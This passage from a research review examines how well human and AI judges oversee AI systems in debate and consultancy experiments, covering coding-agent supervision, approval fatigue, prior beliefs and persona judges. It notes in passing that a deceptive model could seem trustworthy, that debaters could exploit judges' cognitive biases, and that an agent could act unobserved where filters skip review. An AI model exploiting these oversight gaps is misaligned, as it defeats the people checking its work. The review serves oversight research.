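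A further ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They were right 73% of the time, almost exactly the same as the others, but their scores varied far more. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who saw the AI's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. The standard deviation was 12 percentage points in this group, and only 4 among people who saw the AI's answer without the research questions. Someone who always accepted the AI's answer would score exactly 75%, and most people who saw it ended up close to that. (Ten is a small group, and the researchers didn't assign people to it at random.)

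The comparison suggests that a judge who sees the AI's answer first and moves towards it will disagree with the AI less often, leaving the overseer with fewer signs of error. If a person working alone is right 73% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the AI, the two will disagree on 73% of the AI's errors. The real figure would be lower because hard questions are often hard for both, but the disagreements would still show the overseer where to look again.

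The six research questions didn't help. People who received them were right 73% of the time, against 74% for those who didn't. Subject experts reviewed the questions for the twelve answers GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% of those questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

The first 67 participants earned a flat $17.50 per question, while the last 39 could earn a further $15 for each correct answer. Among people without the research questions, accuracy was 74% in both groups, and the better-paid group still grew more confident in wrong answers. The researchers changed the instructions at the same time and didn't assign people to the two pay schemes at random, so this isn't a clean test either. But the results fit the idea that many of these judges didn't check the answers properly because they weren't able to. They could search for 20 minutes and still not know enough surgery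 or contract law to recognise the flaw.

### An earlier success, looked at again

In an experiment that Bowman, Hyun and colleagues reported in 2022, people who talked with a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. The researchers suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

When Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts, they found that people taking a test of factual knowledge sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the right answer and 5.6 when they got a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. People did best when they sent no messages. This suggests a simple strategy of answering the question yourself if you know the answer and otherwise accepting the model's.

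That strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even if the person never checks the model's answers. If a person is sure of 20% of the answers and the model is right on 60% of every kind of question, the person gets 68% right by answering the questions they are sure of and deferring to the model on the rest. The gain disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person is sure of.

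The transcripts don't prove that people followed this rule. They probably talked longer about questions they found hard, and would have got more of those wrong anyway. The rule also doesn't explain the results of the experiment's other task, in which people had five minutes to answer questions about a long story. Nobody could know those answers in advance, and the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy, but people with the model still did better than either the model or people alone.

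A review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, cited by Recchia and colleagues, is consistent with the reanalysis. People working with an AI usually did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. AI oversight is mostly concerned with the second case.

None of this shows that debate fails with human judges. Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested simple protocols on people without expert knowledge, and that their results provide little evidence about longer debates. They also knew of no published experiment in which a protocol with human judges had beaten open consultancy with a frontier model.

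### Programmers supervising a coding agent

Many people now oversee AI agents, which carry out whole tasks and return the finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well people oversee these agents, first through interviews and then in an experiment.

In the interviews, 12 regular users of AI said they checked less when a task mattered little, when they were in a hurry, or when the AI had done well so far. Some did this on purpose. Others noticed only later, including one who said a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". These accounts are believable, but they are self-reports and can't show how much more anyone checks when the stakes are high. The experiment didn't vary the stakes.

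In the experiment, 36 programmers each used a coding agent to write six short functions. Two of the agent's functions were correct, two contained a mistake that made the automated checks fail, and two contained a hidden mistake that the checks missed. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 hidden mistakes with a recorded outcome.

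Hardly anyone just looked at the passing checks and moved on:

| What the programmer did | Hidden mistakes (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Looked beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the mistake | 35 |
| Recognised the mistake from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Programmers fixed the other two mistakes without a targeted test. The biggest losses came from checks that were too general. In one task, the agent's code for a running bill ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor asking the agent to "check" its work would reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. A judge who reruns the example and approves the code has made an effort but provided no oversight of refunds, because the verdict would have been the same whether or not they worked.

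The programmers mostly didn't realise when they had left a mistake in the code. After 79% of the mistakes they failed to fix, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the mistake and 5.8 minutes on the rest. Some of that difference is probably time spent repairing the code after finding the mistake, so it doesn't by itself show that more time leads to better oversight.

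Expertise seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden mistakes, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Dissanayake and colleagues also found that when a hidden mistake came in the task right after a visible failure by the agent, programmers fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When the agent completed a task correctly in between, they fixed the hidden mistake in only one of 11 cases. This suggests that a single success could restore misplaced trust, which matches what people said in the interviews. However, the second figure comes from just six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty.

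### Approval fatigue

A programmer working with an agent all day may face hundreds of small decisions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says these frequent requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports the best-known figure, that users approve 97% of these requests. This figure alone can't show fatigue, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of the requests if 97% were harmless, and Anthropic acknowledges that most probably are safe. Stronger evidence would be people approving harmful requests that they would have caught earlier in the day.

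*Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (2026), a blog post about Anthropic's data, contrasts these approvals with Claude Code's plans for whole pieces of work, which users accept less readily. Perhaps people look harder at a few large decisions than at many small ones. A plan also gives them more to disagree with.

In another Anthropic study, which covered millions of interactions, experienced users approved fewer steps one by one but interrupted the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. In a report on managing the risks of AI agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) take this as a sign that oversight changes form with experience rather than disappearing. That may be right, but an agent that runs longer without asking also gives its user more occasions to interrupt, and the finding doesn't show whether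 users interrupted when they needed to.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that human oversight weakens over time because people who only approve an agent's work lose the skills they need to judge it. If developers then train the agent on those approvals, it may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes later approvals even less careful. This is a position paper that draws on other people's studies, and the training loop is a hypothesis. In Dissanayake and colleagues' short experiment, oversight improved, with the share of hidden mistakes fixed rising from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. However, the programmers had seen their first results by the second half, and most people who approve an agent's commands never see theirs.

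### When is it reasonable to defer?

For someone who just wants an answer, deferring is often the right choice. Suppose an agent's code has a 2% chance of being faulty, a careful review catches half of all faults, and the review takes £10 worth of time. Reviewing is then worthwhile only if an undetected fault would cost more than £1,000. So it makes sense to skip the review for a throwaway script but not for a payment system, which is roughly what the interviewees described doing.

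But the calculation needs a fault rate, and finding one requires checking some of the work. Experts had verified the answers in Recchia and colleagues' study, so the researchers could tell their judges that the AI was usually right. An overseer has no such figure for questions that nobody else can answer. A long record of approvals can't provide it, because a judge who approves everything gives a bad system the same record as a good one.

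A judge who defers to the AI adds nothing to its answer, which defeats the purpose of having a judge. In training, a verdict that repeats the AI's answer rewards right and wrong answers equally. When an agent asks for approval to delete a database, it asks so that the judge can catch the rare case in which deleting it is a mistake, and a judge who approves because the agent is usually right will miss that case.

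Recchia and colleagues point to a more troubling case, in which a judge has to decide whether a powerful model is telling the truth about its own goals. The judge may be inclined to believe the model because it has been so competent at everything else, but a deceptive model could be just as competent.

A debate judge who can guess which answer the AI would have given if asked directly may favour that answer before reading the debate. Recchia and colleagues call this an implicit consultancy effect and suggest testing for it by showing judges the AI's answer first.

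### Fewer requests, better requests and other remedies

Several developers want to reserve human attention for important decisions. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's Operator agent asked users to confirm actions with real consequences, required them to actively supervise it on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some risky tasks. Microsoft has argued that only high-impact or uncertain actions should reach a person.

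Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, five of them harmful, and a tired user who reviews them all catches one of the five. A filter then shows the user only the 50 actions that look riskiest, and because there are fewer to review, the user catches 60% of the harmful ones among them. The user will catch more harmful actions than before if the filter passes on more than a third of them. But no person sees the other 950 actions, so an agent that learns what the filter treats as routine can do harm there unobserved.

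The evidence that asking people for approval less often works comes mainly from Anthropic, which benefits when its agent can run uninterrupted. The company says that auto mode, which lets Claude Code work for longer without asking, matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. An outside comparison would be more convincing.

Improving how people are asked to check an AI's answer has had mixed results. When the model was wrong, seeing arguments for both answers helped Recchia and colleagues' judges, but AI-written research questions didn't. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest telling users which requirements the automated checks haven't covered. This would address the most common failure in their experiment, but they haven't tested it.

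Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular breaks and rotating people between tasks. Both should help with tiredness, but they don't measure either for people overseeing agents. Rotation won't help a judge who doesn't understand the work, and could do harm if it replaces an expert with a beginner.

They also want to separate roles, so that whoever oversees an agent doesn't benefit from approving its output. At present the overseer is usually the user, who gets to finish by approving the work. The best evidence for separation comes from reforms to pollution auditing in Gujarat, but those reforms also included rechecks and, later, pay for accuracy. Without either, a separate reviewer may be impartial but still have little reason to look for the missing refund.

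Planting known errors in an agent's work would show whether the reviewer is still checking, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing one could trigger a break or retraining. Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, though they would have to be frequent if the effect of a failure fades after one good result. Monitoring the reviewer's body and behavior is less promising. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, neither eye movements nor heart rate reliably distinguished successful from unsuccessful oversight. Programmers who fixed the hidden mistake spent more of their time not typing than those who didn't (62% against 43%), presumably because they were reading or thinking, but if an employer rewarded this, programmers would soon type less without necessarily checking more.

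Another proposal is for judges to record their own view before they see the AI's. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' second study did this, and it didn't protect them, probably because most had no useful view until they had done some research. Judges could instead do the 20 minutes of research before they see the AI's answer. Results from the ten people who worked without AI suggest that this could produce a useful second opinion, but it would take 20 minutes on every question, including the three in four that the AI had right.

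## How far do a judge's prior beliefs decide the verdict?

A judge who already has an opinion on a topic, as many people do about vaccines, may read a debate mainly for reasons to keep that opinion. To find out how much this matters, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* surveyed 650 people in the United States about COVID-19 and picked 68 with clear views. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

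### Sixty-eight judges with opinions

Each judge saw a factual claim, such as that men often have higher levels of antibodies than women after exposure to the virus, and said whether it was true and how confident they were. The judge then had three rounds with either one AI consultant or two AI debaters, could ask them questions, and gave a final answer. The consultants and debaters were all GPT-4o, an OpenAI model several generations behind today's. They could cite sources, including misinformation that supported the false side, but the judges couldn't look the sources up. The researchers kept 448 sessions with a consultant and 448 with debaters.

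| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Debate's final advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |

The advantage for sceptics is not statistically significant. (One figure caption in the paper calls it significant, but the text gives a p-value of 0.2, and the number of sessions is too small for a gap of that size to mean much.)

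Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both judges with mainstream views and sceptics. Its advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate and sceptics more accurate. This difference could be due to chance, since a model testing whether debate changed the effect of the judges' beliefs gave a p-value of 0.13.

The sceptics also started out almost as accurate as everyone else, so a person's general view of the pandemic evidently does little to predict whether they will be right about a specific claim. For example, someone who trusts masks may wrongly reject the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The experiment therefore shows how people with strong opinions respond to debate, but it is a weaker test of whether debate can overcome opinions that cause them to judge claims wrongly.

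The comparison with consultancy has a more serious flaw. All 68 judges did the consultancies first. The researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more diligent, which could account for part of the ten-point gap. The rise from 63.2% to 70.1% doesn't depend on that comparison, though less careful judges might have gained less.

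### Who changed their minds?

The published percentages are detailed enough to work out what happened to judges who began with the right answer and to those who began with the wrong one:

| | Ended right after debate | Ended right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Judges who began right | 85% | 69% |
| Judges who began wrong | 45% | 46% |

The two figures for debate are 40 points apart, but they would be about the same if the arguments alone had decided the verdicts. Some of that gap must come from the questions, because a claim that misleads the judge at the start may also be harder for the honest debater to explain. But the judge's first answer clearly had a strong influence too, and the final verdict matched it in 74% of debates.

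Debate also did no better than consultancy at correcting mistakes. Its whole advantage came from judges who were already right and stayed right. By the end, mainstream judges had given up a right answer in 22.9% of consultancies, compared with 8.6% of debates.

Judges' initial confidence also mattered. In debates, judges who began wrong switched to the right answer 62% of the time if their confidence was 40% or less, but only 33% of the time if it was above 70%. In consultancies, those above 70% switched 42% of the time, though the difference from debate could easily be chance. Confident judges who began right gave up their answer in 13% of debates and 27% of consultancies.

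Debate improved calibration. The judges' Brier scores fell from 0.272 before the debate to 0.231 after it, but rose from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. In both schemes, judges initially scored slightly worse than if they had always said "50%", and after consultancy they scored much worse than that. They were overconfident in both schemes, especially when they claimed to be more than 80% sure.

### When the consultant disagreed with the judge

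The consultancies show what happens when the judge hears only one side. The consultant's assigned answer sometimes matched the judge's first answer and sometimes didn't. This table gives the share of judges who changed their answer in each case:

| Consultant's position | Mainstream judges | Sceptical judges | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the judge, and was right | 78% | 72% | 75% |
| Disagreed with the judge, and was wrong | 61% | 39% | 51% |
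| Agreed with the judge, and was right | 9% | 12% | 10% |
| Agreed with the judge, and was wrong | 9% | 28% | 19% |

When a consultant disagreed with them, judges switched to its side 60% of the time. The researchers write that disagreement often made judges resist, but this figure suggests that deference to the AI was a bigger problem in these sessions than loyalty to a prior belief.

Sceptical judges were better at telling good advice from bad. A mistaken consultant persuaded them to abandon a right answer 39% of the time, compared with 61% for mainstream judges, yet they were nearly as willing as mainstream judges to accept a correction. Perhaps people who distrust official accounts also distrust a fluent chatbot. Each figure comes from 40 to 76 sessions, and the same people judged several claims, so the pattern needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

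The table also shows that a second debater made judges less likely to change their answers, whether they began right or wrong. Judges who began wrong changed their answer 75% of the time when they heard only the truth, and 45% when a second debater disputed it. Judges who began right changed theirs 51% of the time when they heard only the falsehood, and 15% when a second debater disputed it. The second debater therefore left more of the verdict to prior beliefs, which helped on these claims because the judges' first answers were right more often than wrong.

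### Can an AI stand in for a partisan?

Recruiting people with particular opinions is slow, so the researchers also tried simulating them. For each human judge, they gave GPT-4o a persona with matching details, including age, education, politics and answers to questions about COVID-19. With debate, the persona judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. The researchers see this as a sign that AI judges with human-like personas could supervise advanced AI.

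Oddly, giving a model a person's opinions, including mistaken ones, made it more accurate than either that person or the model without a persona. This at least suggests that the persona judges weren't reproducing the people's mistakes. In debates, they agreed with their human counterparts 66% of the time, slightly less than the 68% for the model without a persona. Given how accurate the people and the persona judges were, they would have agreed about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. In consultancy, though, personas raised agreement from 52% to 65%.

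Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of simulation more directly in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in Britain for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, before and after reading three Reddit comments on each. Six AI models then imitated each person. None could predict the starting views from a persona. Given the real starting views, five of the six showed no overall lean in their predicted final views but still made sizeable errors about individuals. The simulated views also changed more often than people's real views did, but by smaller amounts.

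The most worrying result for debate is that the models' rankings of how convincing each comment was had almost no correlation with the rankings of the people they were imitating. A simulated judge could therefore reach the same verdict as a person for different reasons, and debaters trained against it would learn which arguments persuade the model. The persona judges in the COVID-19 experiment had one advantage, since their instructions included the person's real views on the pandemic, though not the person's first answer to the claim under debate.

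Earlier work had found that models had trouble playing people who reject facts. *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (2023) reports that simulated people drifted towards accurate information whatever their persona, even when they were meant to be climate change deniers. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024), simulated Republicans and Democrats tended to revert to the underlying model's leanings. By contrast, *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that politically aligned personas badly distorted political news.

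An AI judge given a persona can also hold its assigned belief too firmly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) instructed AI judges to hold a false belief about a scientific topic, then showed them debates on a related claim. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2% but still usually kept the false view. Human judges in the same study became more accurate after debates. An AI that keeps a belief it was told to hold may just be following instructions, unlike a person defending a conviction.

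Simulated partisans are weak evidence about real ones. They may be useful for trying out an experiment cheaply, but the result depends heavily on the model and on how firmly the researchers word the persona. Researchers need real partisans to find out which wording is realistic.

### Debaters who know the judge's views

A debater who knows what the judge thinks can choose arguments, or even a side, to match. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, an earlier study by the same group, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) examined the choice of side. They collected 145 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, on which four AI models gave stable answers. One was whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. The researchers wrote a description of the judge to conflict with each model's own answer,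 then had the model choose which answer to defend before that judge.

The models often switched to the side the judge seemed likely to favour, but rarely switched when they had no description of the judge. If debaters can pick their own answers, both might defend the judge's prior belief, leaving nobody to argue against it. Assigning the sides at random prevents that, but debaters can still tailor their arguments to the judge.

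The experiment can't show whether switching would have helped, because the judge was another AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the researchers told it to be objective, not to play the person in the description. The COVID-19 experiment gives a little evidence on tailored arguments. Its persona judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. Accuracy didn't visibly suffer when the debaters knew the judge's views, perhaps because both debaters knew them and any advantage cancelled out, which couldn't happen with a lone consultant.

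These debaters were also not trained on the judges' verdicts. In the sessions with people, they knew nothing about the judge, mostly offered conflicting evidence, and rarely tried to build rapport or appeal to emotions. Training that rewards winning might change this. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) found that debaters could shift people's verdicts by exploiting common cognitive biases, whether or not the debaters' side was right.

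Carro and colleagues also report that models won more often when they argued for what they believed, and take this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A simpler explanation is that the judge favored answers it already believed, and that it shared the debaters' beliefs. In debates where both sides wrote at the same time, the judge gave the same answer to a question about 85% of the time, whoever argued for it, and Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's own beliefs played a large part. Shared beliefs seem likely for models with similar training, and they would mean that a debater arguing for its own view was usually arguing for the judge's view too.

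Another result fits this explanation. When a different model compared single arguments, it rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments. The better arguments may have lost because the judge had already decided.

### Speaking first and speaking last

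A judge with no opinion on the question may still lean towards whoever spoke first or last. In a sequential debate, the second debater reads the first one's argument before answering, and speaks last. The AI judge in Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiment favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models, by far more than chance would explain.

People may instead favor the first speaker. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, 369 people each read one debate about who had committed the crime in a detective story. They identified the culprit 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when that debater spoke second. However, the experiment used only four stories, and that debater always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so the gap may partly reflect which mysteries were harder.

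Swapping the order, as Khan and colleagues did for their AI judges, is simple if the debaters write at the same time. In a sequential debate, each argument responds to the one before it, so the debaters have to redo the debate with their roles reversed. When a single person judges each debate, choosing the order at random takes less work. The judge's lean toward one speaking position then becomes a random error that debaters can't count on, but the judge gets no better at finding the truth. If the gap Liu and colleagues found really came from speaking order, their judges would be correct about 52% of the time with an even mix of orders.

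### When is a prior belief justified?

A prior belief can affect the verdict without being a bias. Suppose nine out of ten claims that some household remedy cures a virus are false. A judge who starts out 90% sure that the next such claim is false is using good evidence, and should need a strong argument to accept it. The rule for combining the two is

$$\text{odds after the debate} = \text{odds before the debate} \times L,$$

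where $L$ is how many times more likely the judge would be to hear these arguments if the claim were true than if it were false. With odds of one to nine, arguments worth $L = 3$ bring the claim up to only 25%. The judge should still reject it, and isn't being stubborn.

A prior belief is a problem if it doesn't match how often such claims are true, or if it changes how the judge weighs the arguments. The second fault is harder to fix. For example, two judges might each be 90% sure of a false answer and hear a series of independent arguments against it, each of which should divide the odds of that answer by 3. The first judge gives every argument its full weight and is only 25% sure of the false answer after three of them. The second judge discounts unwelcome arguments, dividing the odds by only 1.2 each time, and needs thirteen arguments before the true answer seems more likely.

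A fair judge with strong prior beliefs may look as stubborn as a biased judge in a single debate. Confident judges in the COVID-19 experiment corrected fewer of their mistakes, but that would happen even if they weighed every argument fairly, because they started further from the truth. To find a bias, researchers would have to check whether judges give equally good arguments the same weight whichever side they support.

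Even a justified prior belief can cause trouble in training. If the judge votes for the likelier answer, a debater defending a true but surprising claim about a remedy will lose unless its arguments raise the judge's odds more than ninefold. The AI will learn not to make surprising claims about remedies, although one in ten is true. Rewarding debaters for how far they move the judge's odds would avoid this when they are assigned their sides, because the change in odds depends only on $L$. This still requires a judge who weighs arguments fairly and reports honest probabilities.

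A judge that starts with a correct belief can also ignore the debate without anyone noticing. When Carro and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a true belief about each topic, it was right 91.4% of the time before the debate and 93.4% after it. Almost all of its final accuracy came from what the researchers had told it, so the final figure alone is poor evidence that it judges debates well.

### Should overseers screen out judges with opinions?

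An overseer could try to avoid these problems by choosing judges who have no opinion, but few people have no opinion on public controversies. The reported percentages imply that judges began with confidence of 40% or less in only about 60 of the 448 COVID-19 debates. These judges finished with 77% accuracy, compared with 71% for the most confident group, but an overseer who accepted only them would have lost about 87% of the debates.

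Screening judges by asking about their general views doesn't work well either. Keeping only judges with mainstream views would have raised accuracy after debate from 70.1% to 71.1%, but lowered accuracy after consultancy from 60.0% to 55.9%, because the sceptics were the better judges in consultancy. Some applicants will also hide an opinion once they know it disqualifies them.

Screening out judges with strong prior beliefs also excludes those whose beliefs are justified. A virologist has strong views about vaccines, and many of them are knowledge that helps her recognize a bad argument. It makes more sense to exclude people with a stake in the answer, such as a vaccine manufacturer's employees.

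For everyone else, how a judge responds to arguments probably matters more than what the judge believes. An overseer could test candidates on debates with known answers, some that support their views and some that don't, and compare how often they correct a mistake with how often they give up a right answer. This would require many debates per person, but it would also identify people who never change their minds, whether or not they admit to an opinion.

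The COVID-19 researchers did something similar, perhaps unintentionally, when they picked the 51 judges for the debates. They selected for careful engagement and kept people from both camps, who completed 232 mainstream and 216 sceptical sessions. At least in this group, they could screen out careless judges without excluding either camp.

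## Do AI judges check the arguments or accept them?

An AI judge's verdict may not depend on any checking, even though the judge doesn't get bored and doesn't have to be paid to read a transcript to the end. A language model checks an answer by writing out the work, for example by tracing a program line by line. A weak model may skip this or get it wrong, and any model may do the work and then ignore the result. These failures are hard to tell apart from the outside, because a model can also write something that reads like a careful check without having made one.

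In 2024 Kenton and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debate, with mostly weaker models as judges. When the consultant's answer was assigned at random, judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task. Compared with a judge working alone, debate helped when the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see, but it helped little or not at all on mathematics, coding and logic, where nothing was hidden.

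In Kenton and colleagues' experiments with open consultancy, judges seemed to defer to the consultant. They believed it equally often whether it had chosen the right or the wrong answer, and weak judges ended up roughly as accurate as the consultant. Adding an opponent made judges slightly less accurate when the consultant was right and much more accurate when it was wrong. Kenton and colleagues suspected that models judged poorly partly because they had been trained to answer questions, not to weigh others' arguments.

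### A proposer, a critic and a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues returned to tasks with no hidden information, using much stronger models. One model, the proposer, solved a problem. A second copy of it, the critic, read the solution and decided whether to agree. Both then argued for two rounds, and a weaker model from the same family judged whether the solution was right. The researchers compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution alone. They also tried shorter versions in which the judge saw only the solution, or only the solution and the critic's opening statement.

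The problems were 976 programming-contest tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added more than 700 competition mathematics problems. The table gives each judge's macro-F1, the score that counts right and wrong solutions equally. (The numbers after Qwen and gpt-oss are model sizes in billions of parameters.)

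| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and first critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 122 / 35 | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss 120 / 20 | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 35 / Qwen3 4 | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
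| Maths | Qwen3.5 122 / 35 | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss 120 / 20 | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5 35 / Qwen3 4 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Full debate scored higher than consultancy in seven of the eight comparisons, but the researchers claim a real gain in only five. The smallest judge, Qwen3 4, didn't clearly benefit on either task, and gpt-oss didn't benefit on code.

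One of those five gains disappears when debate is compared with showing the judge only the solution. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 from the solution alone, 0.682 after hearing the proposer defend it (consultancy), and 0.746 after debate. The larger Qwen pair's gain on mathematics shrinks from about 15 points over consultancy to 5 over the solution alone. The gains on puzzles and the larger Qwen pair's gain on code are large by either comparison.

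Giving the judge more text to read doesn't explain the gains on code. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the single consultant with two independent ones, each defending its own solution, the larger Qwen judge's performance didn't detectably change and the smaller one's got worse.

### What the judges did with the critic

Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read each verdict and label how the judge had reached it. A verdict counted as checked if the judge had done some work of its own, such as tracing the program or building a counterexample. The last two columns below give the share of correct verdicts that counted as checked.

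| Debaters / judge | Judge's errors, solution only | Critic's errors | Judge's errors after debate | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, puzzles | 24% | 9% | 8% | 88% | 91% |
| Opus, puzzles | 37% | 22% | 19% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 122 / 35, code | 22% | 11% | 12% | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss, code | 17% | 20% | 17% | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen 35 / 4, code | 25% | 24% | 22% | 67% | 53% |

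The three judges that gained had a critic that told right solutions from wrong ones much more accurately overall than they did alone, and these judges nearly always checked. The other two had a critic no more accurate than they were, and they checked less when a critic was present. With only the critic's opening statement to read, the gpt-oss judge checked 16% of the time and mostly summarised what the other models had written.

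In one of its debates, the proposer's program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the correct output was 1. The critic pointed to this input, though it misreported what the program would print. The judge then made a table of test cases, in which it wrongly claimed that the program had a special rule for zero and printed 1. It declared the program correct with 99% confidence.

The larger Qwen judge did better on a task about building trees with a given total of subtree sizes. When it judged the solution without a critic, it worked through the examples supplied with the problem, marked them as passed and approved a faulty program. When the critic argued that the program accepted totals that no tree could have, the judge made up a three-node case that neither debater had tried and found the fault.

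These labels are rough. Nobody checked them by hand, and on code they come from samples of 51 to 89 verdicts per entry. Sampling error can't explain the fall from 82% to 31%, but it could explain a difference of a few points.

Most of the judges' mistakes were false acceptances. These made up at least 70% of errors in 14 of the 20 combinations of judge and format. After full debate, their share of errors ranged from 67% for the smallest judge to 100% for Gemini 3 Flash. For the three judges that benefited from debate, it cut false acceptances as a share of all verdicts by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed false rejections.

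The two kinds of error also had different causes. When judges accepted a wrong solution, they had usually repeated someone's claim as if they had checked it, or tested the solution only against the proposer's account of the rule. When they rejected a correct solution, they had usually done some checking but made a mistake in it.

The published error rates for the Opus pair show how an explanation can make a judge more agreeable without making it more discerning:

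| What the Opus judge saw | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 65% | 40% | 25 points |
| Consultancy | 96% | 70% | 26 points |
| Debate | 99% | 47% | 52 points |

In signal detection terms, the proposer's defence changed how suspicious the judge had to be before saying "wrong", but the judge remained about as bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. The critic roughly doubled the difference between the two acceptance rates.

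### Checking or rubber-stamping?

A judge that blindly copied the critic would also have become more accurate. In the three successful pairings, the critics were wrong on 9%, 22% and 11% of solutions, and the judges ended up wrong on 8%, 19% and 12%. So the results can't show that the judges had to check the critics' arguments to improve, although all three seem to have checked them.

Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of debate's benefit came from a good critic and a judge that rubber-stamped its opinion, even though they had told the judge to check for itself. They compared the judge's recall, meaning the share of solutions of a given kind that it labels correctly, when the critic was right and when the critic was wrong:

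| Debaters / judge | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120 / 20 | 0.903 | 0.564 |
| Qwen3.5 122 / 35 | 0.875 | 0.466 |
| Qwen3.5 35 / Qwen3 4 | 0.775 | 0.522 |

A judge that always accepted the critic's argument would score 1 when the critic was right and 0 when it was wrong. These judges resisted a mistaken critic about half the time. Part of the drop in their scores when the critic was wrong reflects the difficulty of the problems, because the critic tends to be wrong on hard problems, which the judge would find hard anyway. Showing the judge the same solution with a good critique and with a bad one would separate the effect of the critique from that of difficulty.

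The larger Qwen judge had the lowest recall when the critic was wrong, yet it checked 98% of its correct verdicts after debate. The judge may check, but mainly where the critic points. Most of the critics' errors were missed flaws, so the critics didn't direct the judge to them. The Opus critic endorsed about half of the wrong solutions it saw. In those cases the two models agreed, which is closer to consultancy than to debate.

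### Telling the judge to try harder

The simplest remedy for a judge that doesn't check arguments is to instruct it to. The original instructions for the code judges told them to work through an example, to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to call a program wrong only if they could produce an input on which it failed. They also told the judges to lean towards "correct" when in doubt.

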